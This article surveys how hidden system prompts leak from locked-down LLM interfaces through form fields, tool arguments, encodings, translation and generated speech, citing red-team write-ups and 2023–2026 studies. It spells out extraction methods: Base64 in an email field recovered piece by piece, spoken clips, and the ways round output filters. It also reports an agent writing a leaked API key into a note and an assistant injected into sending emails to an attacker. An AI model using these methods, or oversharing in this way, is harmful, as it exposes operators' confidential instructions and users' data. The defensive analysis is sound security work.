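# Write primitives in locked-down LLM interfaces: how hidden text leaks when the chat output is restricted

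## What is hidden in an LLM application, and what is a write primitive?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a text continues. Companies build applications on these models, such as customer-support assistants, search tools, and assistants that fill in forms or change settings. The user usually sees only part of the text that the model works from. The developer puts instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message and normally doesn't show them. The application also adds other text that the user doesn't see, such as descriptions of the tools the model may call, documents from the company's files, and the model's own intermediate reasoning. The system prompt and this other text together are called the hidden text.

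Some developers also lock down the interface by restricting what the model can show in the chat, often to a few fixed replies. They do this partly because a model that can't write free text in the chat can't recite its instructions there. But the model normally still fills in a field, calls a tool, writes a file or produces a link, and hidden text can leak through any of these.

### What the model receives

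Take an invented example. A shop that sells home routers runs a support assistant, and a customer writes that his connection drops every evening and that he would like a repair ticket. Before the model starts on this message, the application assembles the following:

- a system prompt, which tells the model to be polite, to discuss only routers, to offer refunds of up to £40 without asking a supervisor, and to keep that limit to itself;
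- definitions of two tools, one that searches help articles and one that opens a ticket with a category (from a list of eight) and a summary (up to 500 characters);
- retrieved text: a help article about evening dropouts, two public reviews of the router, and a staff note from the customer's last call;
- the customer's message.

Software cuts these four texts into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and joins them into one sequence for the model. OpenAI documents this in full in its guide to "harmony", the format its gpt-oss models use. Every message has a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), and special tokens mark its start and end. The developer message holds what most people call the system prompt, along with the tool definitions and any required output format. A software library renders the whole conversation as a single list of numbers. If the model calls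 a tool partway through its reasoning, the application sends that reasoning back with the tool's result, so the hidden reasoning also becomes input.

The interface to Anthropic's Claude models similarly combines the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any system prompt from the developer into one system prompt, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*. A definition consists of a name, a plain-text description and a schema, which formally lists the parameters and their types. Anthropic recommends "extremely detailed" descriptions of at least three or four sentences that cover when to use the tool and when not to. Someone who reads the definitions can learn quite a lot about how the application works, though its developer may think of them as code.

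In OpenAI's format, system instructions outrank the developer's, which outrank the user's, and tool results come last. The model learned to follow this ranking in training, but nothing outside the model enforces it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases (David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*). A developer can pass user input to a database as a parameter, which the database engine will never interpret as a command. An LLM doesn't distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares LLMs, which have no separate channel for instructions, to the old telephone network, where control signals and voices travelled on the same line. AT&T solved that problem by moving the control signals to a separate line, after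 which whistling into the phone had no effect on the switch.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to measure how much the role markers matter inside the model. They wrapped identical web text in the markers of each role and trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which markers surrounded the text. Because the text was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When they applied it to a short conversation about gardening in the model gpt-oss-20b, text that sounded like reasoning registered as reasoning regardless of its markers. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation marked as user text.

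Such a classifier shows what a researcher can read from the activations, which may not be what drives the model's behaviour. Ye and his co-authors also tested behaviour by inserting forged reasoning into user messages, then rewording it to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style. The rewording reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%, which is decent evidence that the model relies heavily on style where it is supposed to rely on the markers.

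An older result supports the same conclusion. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) compared models that join the prompt and the user's query directly with models that mark the boundary between them. Despite the markers, they recovered at least 90% of the tokens for 87% of the prompts on GPT-3.5 and 86% on GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones.

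### Prompt injection

Because instructions and data share one sequence, text from an outsider can act as an instruction. Prompt injection, a name that dates from 2022, is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the user types the input, and indirect when the input arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind. Until then, most people had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake's group pointed out that once an application retrieves outside material, anyone who can write that material can try to steer the model without opening the application.

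In the router shop, the customer could inject directly by putting instructions into his message. The author of one of the two reviews could inject indirectly, and the customer would have no idea. Nor would he necessarily notice if he looked at the review, since, as OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* points out, the injected text does not have to be visible to humans as long as the model parses it. (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks.)

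Papers differ slightly on where they draw the line between direct and indirect injection. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) report in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that earlier work distinguishes the two by whether the attacker is the end user or the supplier of third-party data, but they drop the distinction themselves. Classifying by attacker usually gives the same result as classifying by the route the injected text takes. The results differ in a case that Greshake and his co-authors describe, in which a user copies text from a web page and pastes it into the chat along with instructions that the page's owner slipped in. The route is then direct, but the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim.

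### How developers lock an interface down

The simplest measure is the template reply. The application's code picks a prewritten sentence, such as a notice that the ticket form is ready for the customer to check, so the model's own words never reach the chat window.

An intent-based assistant combines templates with a fixed list of actions, or intents. It sorts each request into one of the listed actions, extracts the parameters, acts, and answers with the matching template; a request that fits nothing on the list gets a generic help message. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives*, a write-up by a security company, describes an assistant of this type that added users and searched for devices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a close relative under the name "action-selector pattern". They liken the model in it to a "switch" statement, the programming construct that picks one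 branch from a fixed set. The results of the actions never go back to the model, so a poisoned document that a tool returns has no chance to steer it. (The router shop's assistant falls short of this, since it takes in the reviews before it acts.)

Beurer-Kellner's group also allows a looser version, in which the actions are templates with placeholders that the model fills in. With a pure menu, the model can only choose among options the developer wrote beforehand, but a placeholder for a name or a search term lets it add text of its own.

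Another measure is structured output, in which the developer requires the model to answer in a data format with named fields, and a schema defines what each field may hold. OpenAI warns that putting the schema in the prompt influences the model but doesn't guarantee valid output, which requires enforcing the schema while the model generates tokens. Anthropic offers a strict mode that guarantees that tool inputs match the schema. But even perfect enforcement can't block text that the schema allows. In a weather tool from Anthropic's documentation, the "unit" parameter is a closed type, which accepts only values from a short fixed list, in this case "celsius" and "fahrenheit". The "location" parameter is a free-text field, which accepts any string. Its description asks for a city and state, but the model could fill it with a paragraph of the system prompt and the input would still be valid.

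Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's format labels this reasoning separately from the answer, and the guide tells developers not to show it to end users because OpenAI did not train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the final answer. Applications therefore tend to discard or hide it.

All of these measures act on the output and remove nothing from the input. When the router shop's model writes the ticket summary, the refund limit is still in its input. The template in the chat window doesn't affect what goes into the summary.

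### From memory corruption to form fields

The term "write primitive" comes from software exploitation, the craft of turning bugs into control over a program. A primitive is a dependable operation that an exploit writer builds from a bug and can use repeatedly. *Exploitation Primitives*, a university course page from pwn.college, lists arbitrary read, arbitrary write and arbitrary call. *CWE-123*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the classic write, in which the attacker can put any value at any location in memory. The attacker often gains this ability through a buffer overflow, in which input runs past the end of the space that the program reserved for it. The attacker can then overwrite the stored address of a function so that the program jumps to malicious code. MITRE notes that writing a single byte can be enough, sometimes because the attacker can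 repeat the write.

For an LLM, a write primitive is any operation that lets an attacker make the model place text of the attacker's choosing somewhere, such as a field, a tool argument, a file or a web address. The attacker has far fewer places to write than in memory corruption, because the model can write only to places the developer connected to it. But he doesn't need to know the text he is writing, as he generally would when corrupting memory. He can describe text he has never seen, and the model copies it from its input. Because one operation can both read and write, the main concern shifts from control of the program to the secrecy of the model's input.

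The LLM version is also less dependable, because the model may decline, paraphrase, or make up a plausible system prompt. To detect made-up prompts, Zhang's team trained a second model that estimates, from several extractions of the same prompt, whether a given extraction is genuine. There may also be no bug to patch in the ordinary sense, because the shop built the assistant to fill in the ticket summary.

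### When a write becomes a leak

Suppose an attacker gets the model to copy the refund limit into a log file that only the shop's engineers can open. The attacker has a write primitive but learns nothing, because a leak also requires a way to read what was written. A write primitive and a way to read its output together make a channel.

This is an old idea in computer security. The US standards institute NIST defines a "covert storage channel" as a system feature that lets one entity signal to another by writing to a storage location that the other later reads, directly or indirectly (NIST's *covert storage channel*). In its entry on such channels, MITRE gives the example of someone using a file meant only for audit records to pass on passwords. A ticket summary that contains part of a system prompt is a similar misuse, except that the sender is the application's own model, acting on instructions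 from the person who wants to receive it.

NIST's word "indirectly" covers cases like the log file, which becomes a channel if the shop later shows its entries to customers on a "my requests" page. Whether a write is a channel therefore depends on the rest of the application and on who the attacker is. Three attackers differ enough on this point to need separate treatment.

*The user who wants the hidden text* types directly into the application and reads whatever it shows him. Zhang and colleagues write the ordinary case as f(q) = LM(p, q), where p is the secret prompt, q is his query, and LM is the model's response to both. He sends a series of queries (they assume about 100) and tries to piece p together from the responses, without access to the model's weights or token probabilities. In a locked-down interface, the chat returns a template instead of LM(p, q), and he sees only the parts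 of the response that surface elsewhere, such as in a form on his screen, a record he can open, or a file he can download. The ticket summary in the router shop is a channel for him if the form shows it to him for checking. He can see what each attempt produced and adjust the next one.

*The third party who plants instructions in content.* The attacker who wrote the router review can use it to instruct the model, which may then write the information she wants into the ticket summary. But she cannot see the customer's screen, so she needs a way to have that information sent to her. Greshake and colleagues describe how planted instructions can direct a model to use its tools and programming interfaces to communicate back to the attacker. A request to a web server she runs would be enough. She may also want more than the system prompt, because the conversation belongs to someone else and contains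 the staff note about that customer.

*The tool provider.* When a model calls a tool, it produces a structured request, which is carried out by the developer's application or, for certain tools, by the model company itself, as Anthropic explains for its own models. Often the application passes the request on to an outside business. If the router shop rents its ticket system from a helpdesk company, that company receives every summary, and hidden text may reach it simply because the model put too much into an argument. A malicious provider can also try to steer the model through the tool's results, which it controls, and the tool's description, which it may have written. In OpenAI's format, the results have the lowest rank, but the description is part of the developer message, which ranks above anything the user types.

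## How did a form field reveal a system prompt that the chat could not?

The main published example of a leak through a form field is a test that Winston Ho, a senior security engineer at Praetorian, described on 13 January 2026. The target was the intent-based assistant mentioned earlier, which added users and searched for devices in an administrative application. Its chat replies were templates, but the testers got the model to write its system prompt into the email field of a form on their own screen and read it there.

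### The request

When an ordinary user asks this assistant to add someone named John and gives John's email address, the application enters the name and address in a form. The chat shows a template that asks the user to review the details and click "Add".

A plain request for the system prompt would have matched no intent and produced only the generic help message. Praetorian's request began like any other request to add a user, so it matched an intent. In place of an email address, it asked for an encoded copy of the first paragraph of the conversation. The developer's instructions come before anything the user types, so that paragraph was part of the system prompt. The model put the encoded text in the email field, and the chat showed its usual template.

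This works because an LLM generates the value of a parameter, so the value doesn't have to appear word for word in the user's message. This is often useful, such as when an honest user asks for an account for "the colleague I mentioned earlier" and the model works out the name from the conversation. The testers made the same kind of request, but referred to text the user was not meant to see.

The encoding was Base64, a standard way to write any data using only 64 ordinary characters. It encodes line breaks too, so several lines of text fit into a one-line field. Praetorian says the encoding produced clean output and could get past content filters. A filter that looks for phrases from the system prompt would not find them in a Base64 string, but Praetorian doesn't report that this application had such a filter, so this case isn't evidence that Base64 got past one.

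The "Search Device" intent leaked in the same way. The testers asked for a device search and described encoded text from the system prompt as the search term. The chat replied with the search template, and the search field contained the encoded text. According to Praetorian, every intent that filled in form fields had this weakness, though device search is the only other one the firm describes.

### Recovery in pieces

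Praetorian reports that the email field cut off its contents at about 100 characters. To get the rest of the system prompt, the testers repeated the request for text starting at position 0, then 100, then 200, and so on, and joined the pieces. Each repetition was a new request to add a user, so each matched the intent and filled in the form again.

The sample that Praetorian published doesn't fit this account of the limit. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters and fills up an incomplete last group with equals signs. The published string is 136 characters long and decodes to exactly 100 one-byte characters. A field that cut off its contents at 100 characters could not have held the whole string, and the cut would have removed the two equals signs at its end.

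So each piece contained 100 characters of the system prompt before encoding, and the field accepted at least 136 characters. If the limit had applied to the encoded string, each request would have yielded only 75 characters of the prompt, and steps of 100 would have skipped the last 25 characters of every hundred. Praetorian says it recovered the full prompt, which is consistent with pieces of 100. A 2,000-character prompt would take 20 requests in pieces of 100, or 27 in pieces of 75.

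It isn't clear what cut the text at 100 characters. The model did the encoding, so a limit in the form could only have acted on the encoded string. The request behind the sample may have been for 100 characters, but the request printed with it was for the whole first paragraph, and the sample breaks off mid-sentence. A language model would also be unlikely to hit exactly 100, since models read tokens and are often bad at counting characters. Praetorian may have produced the sample with a script, for example to disguise the real prompt. That would be normal in a security write-up, but the sample would then not be raw output from the model.

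Bad counting would also affect the reconstruction. A piece that starts a few characters late leaves a gap at the join, and one that starts early repeats some text. Praetorian doesn't discuss how well the pieces fitted together.

### Why the templates and the review did not help

The developers restricted what the model could write in the chat, and this worked as far as it went, since the chat never revealed anything. But the same model that read the system prompt also chose the values of the fields, and nothing restricted those to what the fields were for. The email field accepted a string with no @ sign, so in practice it was a free-text field with a misleading label. (Praetorian's suggested fixes include checking that the field holds a valid address.)

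Praetorian concludes from this that any field, log, database entry or file the model can write to is a potential exfiltration channel. An attacker can use one only if they can also read what the model writes there, as the testers could on their own screen.

The template invites the user to review the details so that he can catch mistakes, such as a misspelled name or the wrong address, before the application creates an account. This was no safeguard here, because the user was the attacker and reviewing the form let him read the stolen text. He could copy the text, clear the form and start again without ever clicking "Add". A check that runs only when the user submits the form would also come too late, because the text would already have appeared on his screen.

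Having the user review a form before it is submitted has some value when the user is the victim. Praetorian's testers noticed the leak but had no reason to object. In a case relayed by Willison (2026), a user asked Superhuman AI, an email assistant, to summarise recent mail, and one malicious email made it submit content from dozens of other emails to the attacker's Google Form. A user who had to approve that form first might well have noticed that something was wrong.

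### How much does one case prove?

Praetorian tested one application and doesn't name it or the model behind it. It gives no success rate, so readers can't tell whether the published request worked the first time or only after many other wordings failed. It prints only 100 characters of the recovered text and doesn't compare any of it with the true prompt. The decoded sentence tells the model that it is an administrative assistant for an enterprise management system, which is roughly what anyone would guess. Praetorian also sells this kind of testing and links to its AI security services at the end of the post.

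The basic claim is still plausible, because the mechanism is simple and system prompts leak easily in general. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that over 80% of applications on each commercial platform studied leaked content from their system prompts. That figure isn't a leak rate for locked-down interfaces, and Praetorian's single success isn't enough to estimate one.

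Nobody appears to have published an independent replication on another assistant that answers only in templates. Aviatrix, a cloud-security vendor, calls the case a "critical vulnerability" in LLMs built into AI assistants, but its only source for it is Praetorian's post. Two other pieces of work come closer to a replication. One uses a similar write primitive, and the other recovers text in pieces in a similar way.

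#### Agents that type into a web page

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six GPT-4o agents that operate a phone, a browser or a PC by reading the screen and then tapping, clicking or typing. The researchers built a malicious web page that displayed questions about the agent's instructions as visible text. The agent read the questions from the screen and typed its answer into a text field on the page. As in Praetorian's case, the attacker saw only what the model wrote in a field, not its raw response.

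Unlike Praetorian, Li's group could compare the results with the true prompts. They had an LLM list the structural keywords in each prompt, such as the agent's role, technical terms and function names, and measured what share appeared in the extracted version. Plain requests for the instructions recovered 0% of the keywords on all six agents. For one of the phone agents, the plain attack returned only a sentence telling the agent to answer from the chat history, much like the directive that the attack kept repeating.

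The paper's own method, ExtraHerO, did much better. It starts from a generic outline of a system prompt, with slots for parts such as the role, task, workflow and tools. One LLM writes a question, the agent answers in the text field, and a second LLM compares the answer with the outline to decide what is still missing. If the agent refuses, the attacker restarts the session and continues. ExtraHerO recovered 4% to 77% of the keywords, depending on the agent. The lowest figure came from an agent with very long tool descriptions, because the extracted version captured only their gist.

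Most of the recovered text was paraphrase. ExtraHerO never scored above 7.24 out of 100 on the agents on BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences two texts share. A paraphrase may be enough for an attacker who wants to know which tools an agent has, but not for one who wants an exact copy of the prompt.

These results are compatible with Praetorian's because the tests differed. The questions came from a web page instead of the user, and the plain requests asked openly for the instructions, whereas Praetorian's request presented the instructions as a parameter value. But the 0% result suggests that a writable field alone isn't enough and that the wording of the request matters a great deal. This makes it a more serious problem that Praetorian's post doesn't give a success rate.

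Another example from the same paper shows why recovered text should be compared with the true prompt. In a test on ordinary chatbots, Li and colleagues used a prompt for a warehouse assistant with three functions and a rule for what to do when stock falls below ten units. ExtraHerO recovered all three functions and the rule, and scored 100% on keywords. It also reported that the assistant had to consider supplier reliability, stock rotation and regulatory compliance, none of which is in the true prompt. These additions didn't lower the keyword score, which measures only how much of the original was recovered. An attacker without the original couldn't have told them apart from the real instructions. Praetorian asked for a literal copy of the prompt rather than answers about it, which probably makes invented text less likely, but its readers can't check.

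#### Speech from a video generator

*Inside OpenAI Sora 2* (2025), by Mindgard, another security vendor, describes a case closer to Praetorian's in how the text came out. Mindgard wanted the system prompt of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. The model refused a direct request, according to the firm's shorter companion post, *Lights, Camera… Leakage* (2025). The researchers then asked for the text in other forms. Letters in images and video frames were warped, and QR codes and barcodes looked right but didn't decode. Short fragments came out better, and one mentioned audio transcripts, which gave the researchers the idea of having the model speak the text.

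Speech worked best, although clips could last only about 15 seconds. The clip length limited how much text the researchers could extract at a time, as the field size did in Praetorian's case. They therefore had the model read out one short passage per clip, then transcribed the clips and joined the transcripts. They also had it speak faster than normal to fit more text into each clip. They could specify where a passage should begin by giving its first words, so the model didn't have to count characters.

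Mindgard is more open about its uncertainties. It warns that the order of the recovered passages is probably slightly wrong, and that models can introduce errors even when converting text to Base64. (Praetorian's sample decodes cleanly, which is mildly surprising if the model produced it unaided.) Mindgard also names its target, Sora 2, and gives a timeline. Its researchers started and succeeded on 3 November 2025, and wrote to OpenAI the next day. OpenAI replied that it knew system prompts could be extracted in general, and asked to see a draft. But Mindgard had no true prompt to compare with either, and Sora 2 was not restricted to templates. The case therefore doesn't test form fields, though it supports the idea that a model which refuses in one form of output may comply in another, and that short passages can be combined to recover a longer text.

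#### Fields that leak without an attacker

Agents can also put unnecessary private information in form fields when nobody is attacking. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on business tasks that involved several tools, such as booking a patient's visit or filing a tax return. The benchmark specified which private facts each tool needed, and its simulated tools recorded everything the agents sent. Across the nine agents, over 80% of the message, description and work-notes fields they filled in contained at least one private fact the tool didn't need.

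In one task, GPT-5.5 had to deal with an API key (a password for software) that had leaked through a mishandled configuration file. It completed the task, including replacing the key, but then wrote the leaked key into a note for the engineering team, when it only needed to report that the work was done.

The 80% in this benchmark shows that current models put far more of their input into free-text fields than the task requires, even when no one asks them to. It doesn't measure how often system prompts leak, because the private facts came from the user's request, not from a system prompt.

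## Why do refusals and output filters fail to keep hidden text in?

Developers can usually try two easy defences before they change any fields or tools. They can tell the model not to disclose its instructions and have software check the output for hidden text before anyone sees it. Both make leaks harder, but neither reliably stops someone who keeps trying, mainly because a model can write the same text in more forms than a developer can forbid or search for.

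### Telling the model not to disclose

Many commercial system prompts contain a line against disclosure. Mindgard collected examples from a dozen companies. Some only ask the model not to mention its instructions. Canva's rules out disclosure "in any form, in any language", and Proton's forbids paraphrase as well as quotation, so these companies had presumably seen more than the plain request. (Some vendors publish their prompts, but where they don't, the fact that anyone can list these lines is a bad sign.)

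In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such lines help. They wrote system prompts for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, and had an automated attacker called JustAsk try to extract them. Some prompts had no protection, some had one sentence asking the model not to share them, and some had a 2,500-character section that described the known kinds of attack and told the model to refuse them.

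The researchers scored each extraction by how close its meaning was to that of the true prompt. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, e, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

sim(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) / (‖e_A‖ ‖e_B‖)

Texts that mean nearly the same thing score close to 1. The average was 0.719 with no protection, 0.676 with the plain sentence (6.0% lower) and 0.587 with the description of the attacks (18.4% lower). On Claude Opus 4.5, the plain sentence made the result slightly worse (0.616 instead of 0.600), though a difference that small could be noise.

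An 18.4% lower similarity score doesn't mean 18.4% fewer leaks, or that 18.4% less of the prompt came out. It's also unclear what a model would score if it leaked nothing. The test prompts contained the model's name and developer, general principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and a list of things to refuse, so a model that kept its prompt secret but described itself in the usual way would still have scored well above zero. The 18.4% drop may therefore understate how well the longer instruction worked.

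### Did JustAsk really succeed on all 41 models?

Zheng and colleagues report that a coding agent called JustAsk extracted the system prompts of all 41 commercial models it attacked. The agent chooses from a fixed set of 28 approaches, tracks which ones work on a given model, and makes up to 20 attempts. In their tests, it succeeded on the first attempt against 85% of the models.

For most of these models the researchers had no true prompt to compare with, so they defined success as a consistency score of at least 0.7. This score averages two similarities, one between answers when the same approach is repeated and one between answers to different approaches. This is reasonable because a model that makes up its instructions might make up different ones each time.

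But answers can also agree because they come from the same training. Most assistants describe themselves as helpful, honest and unwilling to assist with crime, however they are asked. In a worked example in the paper's appendix, two such generic descriptions score 0.891, which is counted as a successful extraction "with high confidence".

Step3, a StepFun model, counted as one of the 41 successes with a consistency score of 0.770, even though its answers named three different developers depending on JustAsk's prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer at least once. The paper attributes this to training on other companies' models. That is probably right, but it would mean that at least part of the answer came from training data and not from a system prompt.

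Some of the models may not have had a hidden prompt. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Such requests normally include only the caller's system prompt, unless the model's provider adds something.

The paper reports a 100% success rate, but by its own grading only 2% of the recoveries are verbatim. Another 29% are detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% are weak, meaning a basic identity and generic guidelines. The success rate falls to 46.3% when the threshold is raised from 0.7 to 0.85.

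Comparisons with a true prompt are better evidence. The highest similarity was 0.94, for a helper agent inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The true prompt came from unpacking the software package Anthropic distributes. JustAsk's version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 against the one xAI published. Its versions scored 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI, two open-source coding tools whose prompts are in their source code.

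Two generic descriptions can reach 0.891, so even 0.94 isn't decisive by itself. The content of the Claude Code extraction is more convincing, because both versions contain the same ban on creating, modifying or deleting files and the same tool restrictions, which a model would be unlikely to guess.

Zheng and colleagues support their measure with tests on known prompts, in which consistency and similarity to the true text rose together, with a correlation of 0.94. But those tests didn't include any cases where there was no prompt to find. They acknowledge in their limitations section that without a public prompt to check against, the score measures agreement rather than accuracy. JustAsk shows that several real products leak much of their prompts, but not that all 41 models did.

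### Refusals that depend on the wording

Planting a secret makes it easier to tell a leak from a guess. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts containing confidential details and kept the 46 that didn't leak when they asked directly. They then asked for the instructions in a named format, which could be one that leaves the words readable, such as YAML (a plain layout for configuration files), or one that disguises them, such as Base64.

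They also tested a defence in which a reasoning model rewrote each system prompt before deployment. The rewritten prompt forbade partial as well as full disclosure and put confidentiality above any user request. The table shows the share of prompts that leaked before and after the rewrite.

| Model | YAML, before | YAML, after | Base64, before | Base64, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 63% | 9% | 0% |
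| GPT-3.5-turbo | 85% | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 89% | 54% | 9% | 4% |

(The paper covers three more models, but their published rates fit 29, 30 and 34 prompts instead of 46, and it doesn't explain why.)

Sahu and colleagues think that the models handle a request for YAML as a formatting job rather than a request for disclosure. Mindgard gives a similar explanation for other cases. A rule that tells the model not to reply with its instructions may not stop it from producing a web page that contains them. Small changes in wording that a person would read as meaning the same thing also often changed the result on the same model.

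The rewrite clearly helped, and it nearly eliminated the YAML leaks for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the leak rates count fragments and paraphrases as well as full copies, so a 96% rate doesn't mean that 96% of the prompts leaked in full. All four models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested a much wider and more recent set of models, the 363 text models in OpenRouter's catalogue on 6 October 2026. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character string. The prompt ordered the model never to reveal the string and explicitly ruled out forms such as poetry, riddles and translation. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to extract the string.

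It succeeded on 296 models and failed on 50, a success rate of 86%. Another 17 models could not be tested. In one stretch of about five and a half hours without human steering, the agent got the string from 59 more models.

Although the system prompt forbade translation by name, 170 of the 300 leaks involved a language other than English, usually French. (The total of 300 includes four models released after the catalogue was fixed.) The researchers tried translation first and set each model aside once it had leaked, so the 170 leaks don't show that translation works better than other approaches.

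A single leak was enough to count, however many attempts it took. That is a harsh test of reliability in general, but it suits a system prompt, which is often the same for every user and needs to leak only once. The string had no meaning, and a model might be less likely to leak something labelled as a password. Many models in the catalogue are cheap or niche, but Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked too.

### Searching the output for the hidden text

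An output filter is ordinary software that compares the model's response with the hidden text and blocks the response if they match, so it doesn't rely on the model to refuse. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned an empty response whenever the model's output shared a 5-gram (five consecutive words) with the secret prompt. The filter cut the success rate of their basic attack, which asked models to repeat the prompt, to 0% on Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

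The researchers then asked for the prompt in an altered form, either with a symbol between the words or encoded with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They tried this on three other models, with three sets of prompts, and counted an extraction as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt. On Alpaca-7B, the smallest model, the success rate stayed near 0%. It was 24% to 46% on Vicuna-33B and 68% to 80% on Llama-2-chat-70B.

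Without a filter, the same attackers had recovered 92% to nearly 100% of the prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, so the filter still stopped some extractions. Nearly all the successes came from the added symbols, because none of the three models could apply the cipher correctly.

The models are long obsolete, but the reason the filter failed still applies. Call the hidden text p and the model's output y. The filter applies some test F(y, p) and blocks the output if it finds a match. The attacker only needs to be able to work out p from y, so he asks for y = E(p), where E is any change he can reverse. The text gets out if F finds no match between E(p) and p.

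A developer can improve the output filter by making it remove symbols, decode Base64 or translate the output into English before comparing it with the hidden text. Each addition catches only one or a few ways of disguising the text. The attacker needs only one way that the developer missed, and can invent one and explain it to the model in the request.

The attacker mainly needs the model to carry out the change E accurately. Alpaca-7B couldn't, which is why the filter worked. A more capable model can follow more of these instructions, so the number of usable changes grows while the filter stays the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubted that any filter could prevent extraction as models improved. The 2023 models in this test would probably have botched the Base64 encoding in Praetorian's form field, for example.

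Zhang's group also found signs of this in real products. Microsoft had told Bing Chat to refuse to discuss its prompt. Asking for the prompt in English failed, but asking for a Japanese version worked, and the researchers translated the result back into English. They think a filter had been blocking the English text, although they couldn't see one from outside.

For Claude 3 Sonnet, the researchers could compare the extracted prompt with a published version. The text they extracted through French was close to it, but lacked three sentences and had one extra. Extractions through other languages had the same differences, so the researchers suspect that Anthropic had since changed the prompt. If so, agreement between extractions was a better guide to the prompt in use than the published version.

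#### What about current models?

None of the 2026 tests above put a filter between the model and the attacker, so they can't update the 2023 figures, but they do suggest which leaks a filter would stop.

A copy of the system prompt in YAML keeps most of its sentences intact, so a 5-gram filter would catch it. Base64 would get past the filter, but in the test by Sahu and colleagues it worked on no more than 9% of the prompts for the four models in the table. They had checked beforehand that each model could produce the encoding, so the low rate is probably not due only to lack of ability. At least on those models, refusals and filters complement each other, because the forms that models produce most readily are also the easiest to detect.

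Translation is harder to block. It changes nearly every ordinary word, so a filter that looks for English phrases misses the hidden text, and many models still seem willing to translate it. A filter could translate the output before checking it, but the attacker can then ask for a translation with symbols between the words.

Filters can also block correct answers to honest users. System prompts often include things the assistant is supposed to say, such as a greeting or the terms of a returns policy. In the router shop, a filter that blocked every five-word match could blank out a correct answer about refunds, but a looser filter would let more of the prompt through. An attacker can also infer from a blank response that the output probably contained something from the prompt, which helps him test guesses.

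### Hidden text in pictures and speech

A filter that checks only text will miss hidden text that leaks through another medium, such as speech or images. In November 2025, Mindgard recovered Sora 2's system prompt from speech in its generated videos, after attempts with images had mostly failed.

Mindgard attributes the failures to how image generators are trained. Training rewards plausible pictures, and a word with one misshapen letter looks almost as plausible as the correct word. In video, the model also generates frames separately or in small batches, so a word can be right in one frame and wrong in the next.

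Machine-readable codes require even more precision. A QR code needs exact geometry, and some data formats include a checksum, a number calculated from the data so that software can detect errors. The model only approximated the geometry, and it made up the checksums. Adding redundancy and error correction helped only a little. People also mistook the results for valid codes, since they tend to accept a code if the squares are roughly in the right places.

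Speech avoids most of these problems. Words come in a fixed order, and transcription software can recognise a word even if the pronunciation isn't perfect. The prompt Mindgard recovered has roughly 400 words. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, it would fill 11 of the 15-second clips, but at the triple speed the researchers asked for, it would fit in four. Mindgard recommends limiting output length where possible, but its own success suggests that a limit mostly means the attacker has to send a few more requests.

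OpenAI was already checking Sora 2's speech when Mindgard tested it. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published about five weeks earlier, describes safety models that examine audio transcripts, video frames and scene descriptions, and a separate monitor that can block a finished video. In OpenAI's tests, these checks stopped between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe outputs, depending on the category.

But the categories were sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. The card doesn't mention system prompts, and a spoken passage about aspect ratios and frame rates fits none of those categories. So OpenAI was moderating the transcripts that contained its system prompt, but apparently wasn't checking them for it.

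Sora 2 is weak evidence that leak filters on audio fail, because it may not have had one. Software that compared each transcript with the system prompt would probably have caught Mindgard's clips, which were in plain English. To try to get past such a filter, an attacker could have asked for the speech in another language.

The case also provides little evidence about non-disclosure instructions, because the text that Mindgard recovered contains none. The firm suspected that the model initially refused because it had been trained against familiar requests.

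### Other ways to detect a leak

#### A second model as reviewer

Some developers have another model check each output for leaks. This can catch paraphrases, translations and summaries, which a search for matching words would miss. Sahu and colleagues used such a model to score their experiment. It received the system prompt, the attacker's request and the response, and output only "Leakage" or "No Leakage". They compared a sample of its verdicts with human judgements but don't report how often the two agreed.

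Reviewing is harder in a live product because the reviewer has to interpret whatever the main model can write, but developers will often choose a smaller model as the reviewer to save time and money. An attacker can then look for an encoding that the main model can produce and the reviewer can't decode. The attacker may also be able to get the main model to write text that misleads the reviewer, since the reviewer is vulnerable to prompt injection too.

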